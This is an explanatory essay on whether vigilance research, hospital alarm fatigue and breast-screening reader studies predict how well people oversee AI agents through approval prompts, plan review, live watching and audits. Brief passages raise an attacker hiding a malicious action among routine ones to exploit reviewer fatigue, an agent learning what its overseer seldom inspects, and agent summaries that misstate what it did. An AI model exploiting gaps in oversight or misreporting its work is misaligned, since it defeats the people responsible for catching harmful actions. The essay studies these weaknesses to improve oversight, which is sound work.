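# Do vigilance experiments and hospital alarm studies predict how well people oversee AI agents?

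## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Human oversight of an agent means a person can see what the agent does or is about to do, and can stop it, redirect it or undo the result. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and developers commonly design agents to ask for approval as they work. The value of this oversight depends on whether people notice the rare harmful action among many harmless ones.

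Two older lines of research give reason to doubt that people will oversee AI agents well. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double steps, and they missed more of them as the session went on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, which means that people detect fewer signals or respond more slowly the longer they spend on a monitoring task. Hospital researchers use the term alarm fatigue when staff respond to alarms more slowly or less often, and they attribute it to exposure to many alarms that needed no action. The usual term for the same problem with on-screen messages is alert fatigue. Many writers on AI conclude that human review of AI agents will fail too, because watchers tire and people ignore alarms.

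Vigilance experiments and hospital alarm studies may predict how well people oversee AI agents, but the experiments involved people watching pointers and the hospital studies involved nurses moving between beds. A programmer reading an agent's proposed commands is doing a different task.

### Who relies on the inference

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs. They describe users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop looking closely, which they call approval fatigue. Several of their remedies come from older research on vigilance, alarms and screening. They cite a vigilance experiment in recommending enforced breaks, follow a study of clinical alerts in proposing to track how acceptance rates change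 with fatigue, and take the idea of planting known errors partly from airport X-ray screening. Their support for approval fatigue itself comes from more varied sources: an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, a paper on attacks against agents, an anonymous web encyclopaedia of coding patterns, and a 2013 study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

Others use the same reasoning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "oversight saturation" among the dangers of deploying many agents and attributes it partly to repeated approval requests that make review reflexive. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), which cites hospital alarm studies, warns against assigning work as if reviewers never tired. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness when the US government consulted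 on agent security in 2026.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns the inference into a formula, which makes it easier to see how much rests on it. The reviewer's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of actions already sent for review:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, then performance falls by two percentage points with each action until it reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. Turan applied this simulated reviewer to 125 agent actions that an automatic guard had scored for risk. When the guard sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent every action, the share of dangerous ones that got through rose to 57%.

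Turan acknowledges that this result depends on the shape of the curve, which is an assumption that no data on people support. If the reviewer in the same model does not tire, the safest policy is to send everything to the reviewer.

### What a reviewer of an agent does

"Human oversight" covers at least four different jobs.

In the most familiar form of oversight, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve or reject one action before the agent carries it out. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the person edit the action. The reviewer sees a small piece of the work, perhaps a single command, and has to infer what it is for. Because the agent waits, the reviewer controls how long to spend on each action, but not how many arrive. An inattentive reviewer still has to respond before the work can continue, and the easy response is to approve.

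A reviewer can instead approve a plan before the agent starts. The reviewer then makes fewer decisions but has to read more for each one. The agent may also depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nonetheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Watching a live run is the form of oversight most like watching Mackworth's pointer. The agent normally continues whether or not anyone is watching, the reviewer's main action is to interrupt, and not interrupting counts as approval. But a designer can require someone to watch. OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, had a "watch mode" that required active human supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

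An audit happens after the run. The auditor reads logs, a summary or the finished changes, in any order and at any speed, and can go back to a doubtful step. Finding a problem at this stage is too late to prevent the action, but there may still be time to reverse it or to keep faulty code out of a product. An auditor who reads only the agent's own account may be misled, because that account can differ from what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want someone to check such summaries against the raw logs.

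### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

In all four jobs, an item is harmful or harmless, and the reviewer flags it or lets it pass. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful items the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items the reviewer flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI. The theory supposes that every item leaves the reviewer with some impression of danger. Harmful items leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds some threshold.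 Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, or how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the mean, so z(84%) = 1, and by symmetry z(16%) = −1. A positive c means the reviewer flags reluctantly, and a negative c means the reviewer flags readily.

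A hypothetical fresh reviewer who catches 84% of harmful items and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones might get worse in at least two ways.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Has become stricter | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Passes half the items unread | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The stricter reviewer misses nearly twice as many harmful items as before, but d′ is unchanged. The reviewer can still tell harmful items from harmless ones just as well, but now needs more evidence before flagging one. Someone who looked only at hits would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become worse at telling them apart.

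With permission prompts, the main worry is a reviewer who passes half the items unread. This reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates both halve, so the formulas give a lower d′ and a higher c, even though the reviewer judges the items they do read just as the fresh reviewer did. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) treat failure to attend as a third possible cause of missed signals and note that it is hard to distinguish from a combined change in sensitivity and criterion. They also warn about reviewers who raise almost no false alarms. When such a reviewer only becomes stricter, hits fall but F has little room to fall with them, so the calculated sensitivity drops even though the reviewer's true sensitivity may not have changed.

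Both rates also require knowing the right answer for each case. Opening a suitcase settles whether it held a knife, but whether an agent should have installed a certain software package without asking is partly a matter of taste. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Turan concedes that personas are a poor substitute for people, but the difficulty is real, because the same flag can be a hit by one reviewer's standard and a false alarm by another's.

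### Why rarity makes most flags false

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are truly harmful. Suppose that it is 1 in 1,000, and that a reviewer has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. By the measures above this is an excellent reviewer, with a d′ of 2.9. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and the reviewer catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless and the reviewer wrongly flags 4,995. So 90 flags out of 5,085 are correct, or 1.8%. In general, with prevalence p, the share of correct flags is

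pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

For half of the flags to be correct at the same hit rate, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 harmless actions. The same arithmetic applies to a machine that raises alarms for people to answer, so most alarms from even a good detector of rare events will be false.

If the reviewer requires stronger evidence before flagging an action, so that c rises by half a unit while d′ stays the same, the hit rate falls to 78% and the false alarm rate to 1.6%. Nearly 5% of flags are then correct, but the reviewer misses 22 harmful actions instead of 10.

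Whether that is a failure of oversight depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a wrong flag. Suppose a missed harm is 50 times as bad, the ratio that Turan assigns to the most dangerous actions. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the odds against harm are 999 to 1. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total harm from both kinds of error should then flag an action only when the evidence is at least 999/50, or about 20, times as likely to arise from a harmful action as from a harmless one. Some of what looks like complacency could therefore be a sensible response to rarity. Turan's own guard did best by sending almost everything to the reviewer, but Turan had filled the test set with hard cases. Of its 125 actions, 83 counted as dangerous, a much higher share than reviewers would see on most working days.

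Rarity also makes the share of actions that people approve, the most convenient statistic about agent review, a poor measure of how well they review. When only one action in 1,000 should be rejected, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions.

### What may differ, and what it means for a finding to transfer

Seven features could make one kind of monitoring a bad guide to another. One is pacing. An auditor's work is self-paced, meaning that the auditor decides how long to spend on each item and when to rest, whereas someone watching a live run controls neither. Another is the richness of the material. In some vigilance experiments people only watch for a pointer to jump, while an agent produces a record of reasoning, tool calls and results that Mitchell and colleagues describe as dense, lengthy and hard to follow. Rich material might hold a reviewer's attention better than a pointer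 does, or it might lead the reviewer to skim.

Settings differ in prevalence and in event rate, which is the number of items presented per minute, harmful and harmless together. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, targets appeared on 2% to 36% of trials, depending on the condition, and observers made more hits and more false alarms when targets were more common. When researchers have found losses of sensitivity, the event rate has often been fast. Feedback also varies, since a person who approves a harmful command may learn of the mistake in seconds, in months or never. Telling observers how they are doing can shrink or remove the vigilance decrement.

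The harm from a wrong flag ranges from a brief delay, when someone rejects a safe command and the agent tries another route, to an unnecessary medical procedure. The greater the harm, the stronger the case for a strict criterion.

The last feature is an adversary who can choose when to act, which Mackworth's experiment did not have. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among 50 routine ones, and if the guard sends most of the routine ones to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that the agent itself learns what its overseer seldom inspects.

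A finding can transfer in its direction, its size or its cause, and evidence that one transfers is not evidence that the others do. The direction transfers if reviewers of agents also catch less as a session goes on. That would justify concern, but it would not tell a designer how often to interrupt people unless the size also transferred, meaning that reviewers' detection rate fell by about as much and about as fast. In Turan's simulation, doubling the reviewer's capacity from 25 actions to 50 raises the safest share of actions to send for review from 64% to 72% and lowers the share of dangerous actions that get through from 42% to 22%.

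The cause is the hardest of these to establish, because Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the situation. The cause also determines which remedy will work. A break may restore a tired reviewer, but it will not change the expectations of a reviewer who has learned that 999 prompts in 1,000 are harmless.

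## The clock-watching experiments and what produces their decline

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching a radar screen for faint blips. The operators had long training and strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. He studied the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

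His observers watched a black pointer step around a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved 0.3 inches every second, according to Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*. At unpredictable moments it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to press a button. Anyone who was looking could see the double jump clearly. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually until the end.

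Mackworth also looked for ways to restore performance. Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on how the observer was doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging observers to pay special attention had no effect. Noyes, in a short history of human supervisory control, adds that shorter spells of work helped and that amphetamines did too for a while. A telephone call is hardly a rest, so if it restores detections, the observer probably had not lost the ability to see the double jump.

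Later experiments confirmed the shape of the curve. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on tank crews, performance usually stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15. Turan's simulated reviewer of agent actions follows a very different curve. A curve based on Mackworth's results would start falling at once, soon level off and show a much smaller total decline.

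### Lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion or not looking

Researchers have argued since 1963 over whether observers who miss more signals over time have lost sensitivity (d′), adopted a stricter criterion or stopped looking. That year, two teams applied signal detection theory to watchkeeping and reached opposite conclusions.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion became stricter during a watch while d′ held steady. But hits did not decline in their experiment, so there was no vigilance decrement to explain. They tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was sometimes slightly brighter. Observers answered yes or no to every flash and said whether they were sure. Again d′ did not fall. Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor found that d′ did fall when people watched a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused. It fell even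 in a forced-choice version, in which observers had to pick an answer every time, so a stricter criterion could not explain the drop.

Jane Mackworth's later experiments partly reconciled the two. When she used brighter flashes as the signal, d′ fell if the flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. When she compared her smoothly moving clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping one, d′ fell only with the smooth one. The decline in performance on the jumping clock, the most famous demonstration of the vigilance decrement, therefore seems not to have involved a loss of sensitivity.

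Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when a task combines a fast event rate with a load on memory. In his test, some listeners had to say when a burst of noise contained a tone, which they could judge from that burst alone. Others heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, with the same share of targets at both speeds. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and speed, as they would if listeners were becoming stricter about what they reported as a target. Sensitivity fell only among listeners who had to remember the usual loudness at the faster rate.

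A person approving an agent's actions has a lot to remember, including what the user asked for and what the agent is allowed to access. But commands that need a decision rarely arrive as often as every two seconds. If Parasuraman was right, the reviewer should become more reluctant to flag actions over time but still be able to tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

See and colleagues challenged that tidy rule in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition they calculated

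effect size = (sensitivity in first period − sensitivity in last period) / √(mean square error for time)

The denominator measures the scatter in the data, so a larger number means a clearer loss of sensitivity. The average was 0.71, and most conditions showed some loss. See and colleagues separated sensory signals, such as a dimmer light, from what they called cognitive signals, which are letters, digits or other symbols. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the averages for each type, shown here with the number of conditions in brackets.

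| Judgement | Event rate | Sensory signals | Symbolic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything needed is present | Slow | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Everything needed is present | Fast | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| Needs a remembered standard | Slow | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| Needs a remembered standard | Fast | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

Reviewing an agent involves symbols at a slow event rate, and only four of the conditions were of that kind. Their results range from no loss to a loss slightly above average. The label "symbolic" also overstates the resemblance to agent review, because one task classed as symbolic was to find a zero among blurred digits. The best summary of the laboratory evidence on sensitivity therefore provides almost no information about work like agent review.

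More recently, researchers have questioned whether the losses of sensitivity in such studies are real. Thomson and colleagues argued that observers in modern vigilance tasks raise too few false alarms for d′ to distinguish lost sensitivity from a stricter criterion. To test this, they asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, most of the other words named everyday objects, but some named creatures without four legs, which produced false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to decline when they analysed all the responses together. But when they compared only the responses to creatures with and without four legs, sensitivity held steady while the criterion still became stricter.

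Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the theory and the methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the literature, and they think rejecting every finding of lost sensitivity is unwarranted. But Klein and Feltmate accept that an apparent loss can be an artefact. In one of their own experiments, A′, an index of sensitivity on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.905 to 0.886. Simulations by other researchers have since shown that A′ can fall when only the criterion has changed.

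A newer method gets around the shortage of false alarms by varying the strength of the signal. An observer who has lost sensitivity mostly misses weak signals, whereas one who has stopped looking misses strong ones too. Researchers who first analysed vigilance data this way found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which the observer did not respond. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies with this method found robust evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses.

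This affects what a designer should do. Making a harmful command easier to recognise would help a reviewer who can no longer tell it from a harmless one, but would do little for a reviewer who did not read it.

### Why performance declines

Signal detection theory describes how performance changes but does not explain why. One explanation is that sustained attention draws on a limited mental resource, which runs down faster than the observer can replenish it. The main support is that people find vigilance tasks hard even though they look easy. Observers report restlessness, fatigue, sleepiness and headaches over a watch, which Grier (2003) considers consistent with prolonged effort draining their capacity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* summarises research in which observers generally rated the mental workload of vigilance tasks above that of mental arithmetic. In one 40-minute session,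 observers' reports of fatigue rose by 120%.

Other psychologists attribute the decline to too little stimulation. In their view, a monotonous task lowers arousal, and attention drifts to something else. The evidence of strain does not rule this out, because boredom can be unpleasant and fighting it takes effort. In the workload studies, frustration and mental demand contributed most to the high ratings.

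The opportunity-cost account explains the decline in terms of motivation. On this account, people keep weighing what they gain by watching against what they could gain by doing or thinking about something else. When nothing happens for long enough, the alternatives seem more worthwhile, and observers shift their attention to them even though they still have the capacity to detect signals.

Observers may also learn how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggested that people at first overestimate how often signals will appear, and so respond too often. As they gain experience, their responses fall towards the true number of signals. This would make their criterion stricter even without fatigue or boredom. Consistent with this, an experiment on signal frequency found that the criterion rose more over time when signals were rarer, while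 d′ did not change.

These explanations predict different results for someone who reviews absorbing material at their own pace. If effort drains a limited resource, interesting material should do little to prevent the decline, and a dense log may worsen it, but a reviewer who can stop when tired should still perform well. If the problem is boredom, a reviewer puzzling over an unusual plan should stay alert, but someone approving the fortieth identical test command may not, even if they control the pace.

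If the decline comes from people weighing opportunity costs, much depends on what else the reviewer could be doing. A programmer whose own work is stuck behind a permission prompt has a strong reason to hurry, and can easily do so when reviewing at their own pace. The decline might then appear first as shorter reading times, an idea researchers have also applied to airport baggage inspectors. If the decline comes from learned expectations instead, neither rest nor greater interest in the task would reduce it.

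These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) set out what each predicts when people do two tasks at once. Overload should harm performance most when events come quickly, and underload when they come slowly. If people are reallocating their attention, one task should improve while the other gets worse. For about 12 minutes, 123 participants responded to some targets and ignored others while also tracking a moving target in a driving simulator. Performance declined at different times on different measures, especially at faster rates, and Rann and Almor concluded that all three accounts had some support. Participants always practised the detection task alone before combining it with the driving, so the experiment was not designed to show whether a second task makes the decline better or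 worse.

### Tasks less simple than the clock

Agent review differs from clock-watching most obviously in its pacing, and the laboratory evidence on pacing is mostly indirect. In most vigilance experiments, events come at regular intervals, which lets observers rest briefly between them. Scerbo and colleagues removed those rests in 1987 by making the timing irregular, so that observers had to watch continuously, and performance got worse. The pauses in a regular schedule therefore seem useful, and a reviewer who can pause at will should benefit. But the experiment changed what observers could do between events and did not let them decide how long to spend on each one, as people can with permission prompts and radiologists can with mammograms.

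Broadbent gave another reason for optimism in his 1971 book *Decision and Stress*. After reviewing the experiments up to then, he concluded that detections decline when signals are brief, but not when they stay in view. Unlike a double jump, a proposed command stays on the screen until someone answers. The comparison is imperfect, because a reviewer can clear a command without examining it by clicking "approve", which the observers in those experiments could not do with a signal.

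Studies of task complexity have produced conflicting results. In 1963 Jerison asked observers to watch three displays instead of one, and the decline began with the first signal. But Adams and colleagues gave observers between 6 and 36 sources to monitor for several hours and found little or no decline. Warm and colleagues found that more demanding mental work could protect performance, although Loeb and colleagues then showed that the benefit disappeared once the demands passed a fairly low level. Practice may explain some of the disagreement. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and the decline then appeared only in tasks that still needed deliberate effort.

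Adams's observers performed steadily for several hours, but they missed many signals throughout. A reviewer of AI agents could likewise show no vigilance decrement because they were reviewing poorly from the start. Anyone who tests reviewers only for a decline over time would miss this poor performance.

Network defence is a closer match, because analysts read symbolic material and look for rare threats among many harmless alerts. Guidetti and colleagues found only three laboratory tasks that simulated this work. In one, McIntire and colleagues had 20 military and civilian cyber defenders watch for three suspicious combinations of internet address and port number while monitoring a graph of network traffic. Performance declined over 40-minute sessions.

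Sawyer and colleagues asked people to watch a list of network connections and respond when a new entry matched one already on the screen. Events came at 8 or 16 a minute. Guidetti and colleagues call the other variable "signal salience", but they give its levels as a 5% or 20% chance, which looks more like prevalence. Participants were detecting about 44% of signals by the end of the session when signals were rare and events came quickly, compared with around 78% in the other three conditions. Performance barely changed when events came quickly but signals were common, so speed alone did not produce the decline. When signals were rare, performance fell sharply after about half an hour at both event rates, and the slower rate is closer to the pace of agent review.

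These tasks still leave out most of what analysts do. Guidetti and colleagues object that participants judged each item in isolation, whereas an analyst interprets an alert in light of everything else happening on the network. They also doubt that a 40-minute session can represent a working day of more than ten hours. The same objections apply to using these experiments to predict how people will review agents, since the danger of a command often depends on what the agent did ten steps earlier.

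Supervising automated vehicles is closer still to overseeing AI agents, because people have to judge what a machine is doing or proposes to do. Drivers of partly automated cars get worse over time at noticing hazards and automation failures. Supervising drones may be easier to sustain. In a two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones and confirmed or changed the software's recommendations. In the harder of the two main tasks, they checked whether the software had correctly picked out enemy tanks. When its recommendations were right only 60% of the time, accuracy stayed fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell during the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students could see that the end was near. Accuracy held up better on the easier task, counting shapes.

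The students also left more images unexamined after the first 45 minutes, as one would expect if they were losing motivation. But on the tank task they accepted the software's recommendations less often as time went on, even when it was right 87% of the time, which is the opposite of approval fatigue. This may be because the software erred on at least one recommendation in eight, often enough to keep giving people reasons to doubt it, unlike an agent that takes one harmful action in a thousand.

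### Whether the laboratory creates the decline

Peter Hancock thinks vigilance researchers have been asking why people fail at a task that nobody should have given them. In *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), he calls the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm that treatment causes. Someone else decides that the observer must watch, for how long and for what, and provides a display that gives little reason to keep looking. Hancock thinks an observer whose attention declines under these conditions is adapting sensibly. He prefers to call the change an increase in "invigilance" rather than a loss of capacity, and he holds the display's designers responsible for it.

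The recovery after a telephone call and the evidence that observers often keep their sensitivity both fit this account well. Animal experiments fit it less well. Klein and Feltmate describe similar declines in rats and jumping spiders, which caffeine reduced or reversed in both species. These animals were also in laboratories, doing tasks imposed on them, so the results do not refute Hancock. They do suggest that arousal contributes to the decline even when the subject does not resent an experimenter's instructions.

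The practical objection to Hancock is that automation itself imposes monitoring. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, published about two decades before his paper, describes how automatic systems had turned operators from active controllers into supervisors. Parasuraman observed in 1986 that even when instruments take over detecting ordinary events, people still have to notice when the instruments malfunction. This monitoring has a purpose outside any experiment, but it can still tire people. The chapter also describes a three-hour exercise in which soldiers on simulated sentry duty watched for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. They became slower to detect the silhouettes, and their mood shifted from vigour to fatigue.

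Hancock's argument is strongest where the designer can choose whether to create a monitoring task. A developer who makes an agent ask before every file edit has created an unnecessary one, and could often remove it by making the edits easy to undo. Monitoring is harder to remove for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money to a stranger, because a person or an automatic filter has to check them first. If a filter does the checking, a person still has to notice when it fails.

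## Breast cancer screening

Researchers can rarely measure vigilance in real work, because it requires watching many people for a long time and then finding out what they missed. Breast screening makes this possible because readers examine millions of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and later tests and cancer registries show which women had cancer. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, only four of which examined people doing their actual jobs. Their own study followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England.

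Two expert readers examine each woman's images, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests, which is equivalent to flagging an agent's action. The readers are radiologists, breast clinicians and specially qualified radiographers, and each must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. They work through batches at their own pace and take breaks when they choose. The median time per woman is 36 seconds. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women, and another 2,046 women developed symptoms and were diagnosed within three years. Researchers can use these later cases to estimate how many cancers the readers missed, although some will have grown after the screening.

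### Fewer recalls and faster reading

The screening software recorded the time of every decision. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treated any gap of at least 20 minutes as a break and numbered the cases after each break in order. They compared the first reader's decisions on early and late cases.

The hit rate did not change detectably over 200 cases, which took most readers more than two hours. In Mackworth's experiments, most of the decline in detection came within the first half hour. The recall rate fell from 4.66% of women at the start of a session to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between 4.66% and 3.24% is 28,400 recalls a year. Readers also sped up, from a mean of 73.7 seconds per woman to 55.1 seconds, and half of that change came in the first 20 cases.

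Taylor-Phillips and colleagues correctly describe this as an improvement in accuracy, but about 99% of the women did not have cancer, so overall accuracy depends almost entirely on how readers classify healthy women. For oversight, the important claim is that readers kept finding cancers, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that false alarms fell.

Readers recalled a larger share of women after longer breaks, with no detectable gain in cancers found. This is unexpected given the vigilance literature. After at least eight hours away, readers started by recalling about 5% of women, compared with 4.7% when the analysis also included sessions that followed shorter breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases without interruption if they want to, whereas English guidance for cervical screening has required a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

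### What reversing the order rules out

The data came from a randomised trial whose designers expected to find a vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomly assigned batches to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. If readers became less alert during a batch, two reading in the same order would be least alert for the same women, whereas with opposite orders one of them would see those women while fresh. Earlier records suggested that using opposite orders would find one more cancer for every 2,000 women.

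Reading the cases in opposite orders did not help the readers find more cancers. They found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the confidence interval excluded the expected gain. Opposite orders also did not help with the first and last five cases in a batch, where any difference in alertness should have been greatest.

This result alone could not show that readers stayed alert, because the median batch had only 35 women and the second reader could see the first reader's decision in 30 of the 46 centres. But there was no effect in the other 16 centres either. The 2024 analysis addressed the short batches by joining those that a reader had worked through without a break.

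Recalls and reading times fell whether readers started at the front or the back of a batch, so differences between early and late cases cannot explain the pattern. If the women at the front had more suspicious mammograms, for example, readers who started at the back would have recalled more women as they went on. This comparison covers only the first 60 positions within a batch, but there is little reason to expect such differences anyway, since staff compiled the lists alphabetically by surname.

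Another possibility is that quick readers who recall few women also work longer without a break. Late cases would then come mostly from those readers, and the average recall rate would fall even if each reader's own rate stayed the same. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, and the fall in recalls remained.

Readers decided for themselves when to stop, and this is harder to deal with. A reader who notices her attention slipping can stop before her 150th case, so the data on 150th cases come only from readers who chose to carry on. Comparing only long sessions does not solve this, because some readers kept going because they were having a good day. The study therefore gives good evidence about people who can stop when they like, but much less about people who have to keep going. The trial also did not record how tired readers felt,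 how many hours they had worked or what else they had done that day.

### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers' criterion rose while d′ stayed the same. They explain the faster reading with the multiple-decision model. Wolfe and Van Wert developed this model in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010) to explain how people search for rare targets.

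In this model, the reader makes a series of small decisions while searching an image. The reader looks at an area and judges whether it is suspicious enough to exceed the criterion. If it is, the reader flags the image. If not, the reader moves to another area, and continues until the search reaches a "quitting threshold" and the reader reports that nothing is there. In Wolfe and Van Wert's experiments, the rarity of targets affected both the criterion and how quickly observers answered that no target was present. It did not affect d′ or how quickly observers reported a target they had found.

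Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that both thresholds also move during a reading session. The reader demands stronger evidence before recalling a woman and stops searching sooner, so recalls and reading times fall together.

Readers who give up sooner would be expected to miss some cancers in areas they never reached. The proposed explanation for why they may not is that experts can get the gist of an image at a glance, in some cases within a quarter of a second, and so look at the most suspicious areas first. The time they save would then come mostly from skipping areas that were unlikely to contain cancer.

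This account fits the data, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that others might too. Wolfe and Van Wert's model explains what happens when targets become rarer, but cancer is no rarer at the 200th case than at the first, so the model does not explain why readers would change during a session. Readers might start with too high an expectation of finding cancer and correct it as they go, which is one of the explanations for the decline in laboratory vigilance tasks. However, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments in which observers became stricter about rare targets only when they received feedback on their answers, and mammogram readers do not find out during the session whether a recall was correct. The shift in criterion therefore describes well what the English readers did, but its cause is still uncertain.

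### Why Norway appears to disagree

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, had already examined the same question in Norway, using almost three million readings by 148 radiologists of mammograms from 610,104 women. They found that radiologists missed slightly more cancers later in a session. Between the 10th and 200th case, the hit rate fell from 88.6% to 84.8% and the false alarm rate from 5.2% to 3.8%. For every 1,000 readings, 0.4 fewer women were correctly flagged and 15 fewer were wrongly flagged. The radiologists sped up, from a median of 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 at the 150th, and Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading explained 17% of the fall in correct flags.

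The same change in criterion could produce both countries' results. If the criterion is low, almost all the women who only just exceed it are healthy, so readers who raise it spare many healthy women a recall and miss hardly any additional cancers. If it is already high, readers who raise it by the same amount miss more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers started with a lower criterion than Norwegian readers.

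The overall figures give little support to the suggestion that the English readers were more lenient. First readers in England recalled 4.8% of women and Norwegian radiologists flagged the same share, though the Norwegians flagged slightly more healthy women (4.4% against about 4.0%). The comparison is rough, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues acknowledge, because the programmes differ. England screens women every three years and Norway every two, so the women and their cancers differ somewhat.

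A simpler possibility is that English readers also found fewer cancers later in a session, but the study could not detect the fall. In the supplement to their paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate the share of women in whom the first reader finds cancer. This share falls from 0.708% near the start of a session to 0.675% at the 100th case and 0.643% at the 200th. The relative fall over the first 100 cases is about 5%, much the same as in Norway. The trend is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of finding a cancer over 200 cases to a 3% rise.

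About 1% of the English women had cancer, including those diagnosed later. If that share was the same throughout a session, the model's estimates imply the following values.

| Programme and position | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2nd case | 70% | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.61 |
| England, 200th case | 64% | 2.6% | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| Norway, 10th case | 89% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
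| Norway, 200th case | 85% | 3.8% | 2.8 | 0.37 |

The hit rates are not comparable between countries, because the Norwegian figures leave out cancers that both radiologists missed. Within each country, d′ barely changes, and c rises by a similar amount in both. On this reading, the two studies agree. Readers became stricter, which spared many healthy women a false alarm but missed a few more cancers, and only the Norwegian study was precise enough to detect the increase in missed cancers.

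The English estimates are inconclusive and depend on how long a gap must be to count as a break. The fall in cancers found is less than half as large if a break is a gap of an hour or more, and there is a slight rise if it is a gap of ten minutes.

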